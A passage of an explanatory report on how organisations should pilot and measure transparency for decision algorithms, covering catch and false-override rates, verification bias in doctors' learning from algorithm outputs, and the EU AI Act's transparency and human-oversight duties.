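A pilot should compare at least three levels of transparency: none, an intermediate amount and the most the organisation could realistically provide. With the increasing returns in the earlier table, testing only the intermediate amount would show a loss of 15, even though the full version is worth 20. Testing only the full version would miss the intermediate option, which is cheaper and better when returns diminish.

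The organisation should randomly assign cases or staff to the levels of transparency. Assigning by case gives a more precise comparison, but staff may apply what they learn from explained cases to unexplained ones. For each level, the organisation should record the catch rate, the false override rate and the time taken, separately for positive and negative outputs. It should also keep the logs of follow-up inquiries that Chen and colleagues recommend.

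In a pilot, wrong outputs are harder to collect than correct ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a pilot needs about 90 wrong outputs per group, or 1,800 cases per group if the algorithm errs 5% of the time. Detecting a rise in the false override rate from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 correct outputs per group. These numbers are higher if each person reviews many cases, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

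The organisation can shorten the pilot by adding archived cases that the algorithm got wrong. It would measure d and f on this enriched set, then enter them into the formula with the algorithm's ordinary error rate. However, staff who see many errors may become more suspicious of the algorithm than they would be in everyday work.

### How overrides hide the algorithm's accuracy

In a hypothetical clinic, an algorithm flags 100 patients for a disease that 40 of them have. Doctors order biopsies for 70 and dismiss the other 30, five of whom have the disease. The biopsies find 35 cases, so 50% of the algorithm's flags appear to be correct, although only 40% are. The doctors dismissed 25 of the 60 false flags (their catch rate) and 5 of the 40 correct ones (their false override rate). The clinic can't calculate either rate, because nobody checks the patients whose flags the doctors dismissed.

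*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) calls this verification bias and studies how it affects what a doctor learns over time. In its mathematical model, the algorithm is either better or worse than the doctor, and she doesn't know which. For each patient, she combines her own judgement with the algorithm's output to decide whether to act, for example by ordering a biopsy. She finds out whether the algorithm was right only when she acts.

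If she strongly believes that the algorithm is better, she acts when it gives a positive output and ignores her own judgement. If she strongly believes that it is worse, she relies on herself. Their proofs establish two ways in which learning can fail:

- If the algorithm is better but the condition is rare, she may never settle the question. While she follows the algorithm, she checks only its positive outputs, and many of those are false alarms because the condition is rare. She loses confidence and returns to her own judgement. She then also checks some patients whom the algorithm had cleared, sees that it was usually right about them, and regains confidence. The cycle continues indefinitely.
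- If the algorithm is worse but the condition is common, she may become convinced that it is better. Many of its positive outputs turn out to be correct, and she never checks the patients it wrongly clears.

Suppose a better algorithm detects 90% of cases with a 10% false alarm rate, while a worse one detects 70% with a 20% false alarm rate. By De Véricourt and Gurkan's formulas, a doctor would doubt the better algorithm forever if fewer than about 23% of patients have the condition, and could wrongly come to trust the worse one if more than about 44% do. This assumes that when she and the algorithm disagree, she would follow an algorithm she knew to be better and overrule one she knew to be worse. In ordinary breast screening, far fewer than 23% of women have cancer.

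This gives another possible reason why experienced staff still overrule a good algorithm. They may lack the evidence that would settle the question, rather than be prejudiced against algorithms. Explaining each output wouldn't supply that evidence.

The remedy is to check a random sample of cases in which nobody acted. If a clinic follows up 20 of 100 dismissed flags and two of those patients have the disease, it can estimate that about ten of the 100 do. It should sample the algorithm's accepted all-clears in the same way. Where a biopsy would be too invasive, the clinic can use a second reading or later medical records. The Swedish mammography study, for example, counted cancers diagnosed within two years. The clinic can also show the results to its doctors. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), Gurkan recommends that people learn from algorithms constantly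 instead of selectively. Summaries of many cases may work better than feedback after each one, which barely improved people's accuracy in the speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues.

### A uniform legal duty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for every system it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. Under Article 14, they must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output.

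These requirements don't yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

The value of an explanation varies widely within the Act's single high-risk category. The same explanation can reduce errors with one algorithm and increase them with a better one. The Act leaves some room for this, because Article 13 requires an "appropriate" type and degree of transparency and Article 14 requires oversight to fit the risks and context. A hospital could therefore argue that information about where its algorithm fails is more appropriate than a heatmap beside every output. Behzad and colleagues' results offer some support for that choice, provided the information is accurate.

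Article 14 requires that people be able to override the algorithm, which is different from encouraging them to. A provider that trains staff to distrust every output may raise the false override rate along with the catch rate. If the algorithm is accurate, this would increase errors while looking like diligent oversight. Providers and regulators could check for this by measuring both rates.

The effect of a legal minimum also depends on whether transparency has diminishing or increasing returns. In the earlier example, a minimum of 0.25 produces a net benefit of 30 with diminishing returns and a loss of 14 with increasing returns. With increasing returns, an organisation that does only what the law requires would pay for transparency without reaching the level at which the benefit exceeds the cost.

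The duty may be justified even if it causes the organisation a loss. The calculation of that loss may leave out harm to patients or applicants that the organisation doesn't pay for, and it leaves out their interest in challenging a decision. But a lender can serve that interest by giving rejected applicants reasons after the decision. It doesn't have to show the loan officer the same explanation beforehand, which might lead to worse decisions.
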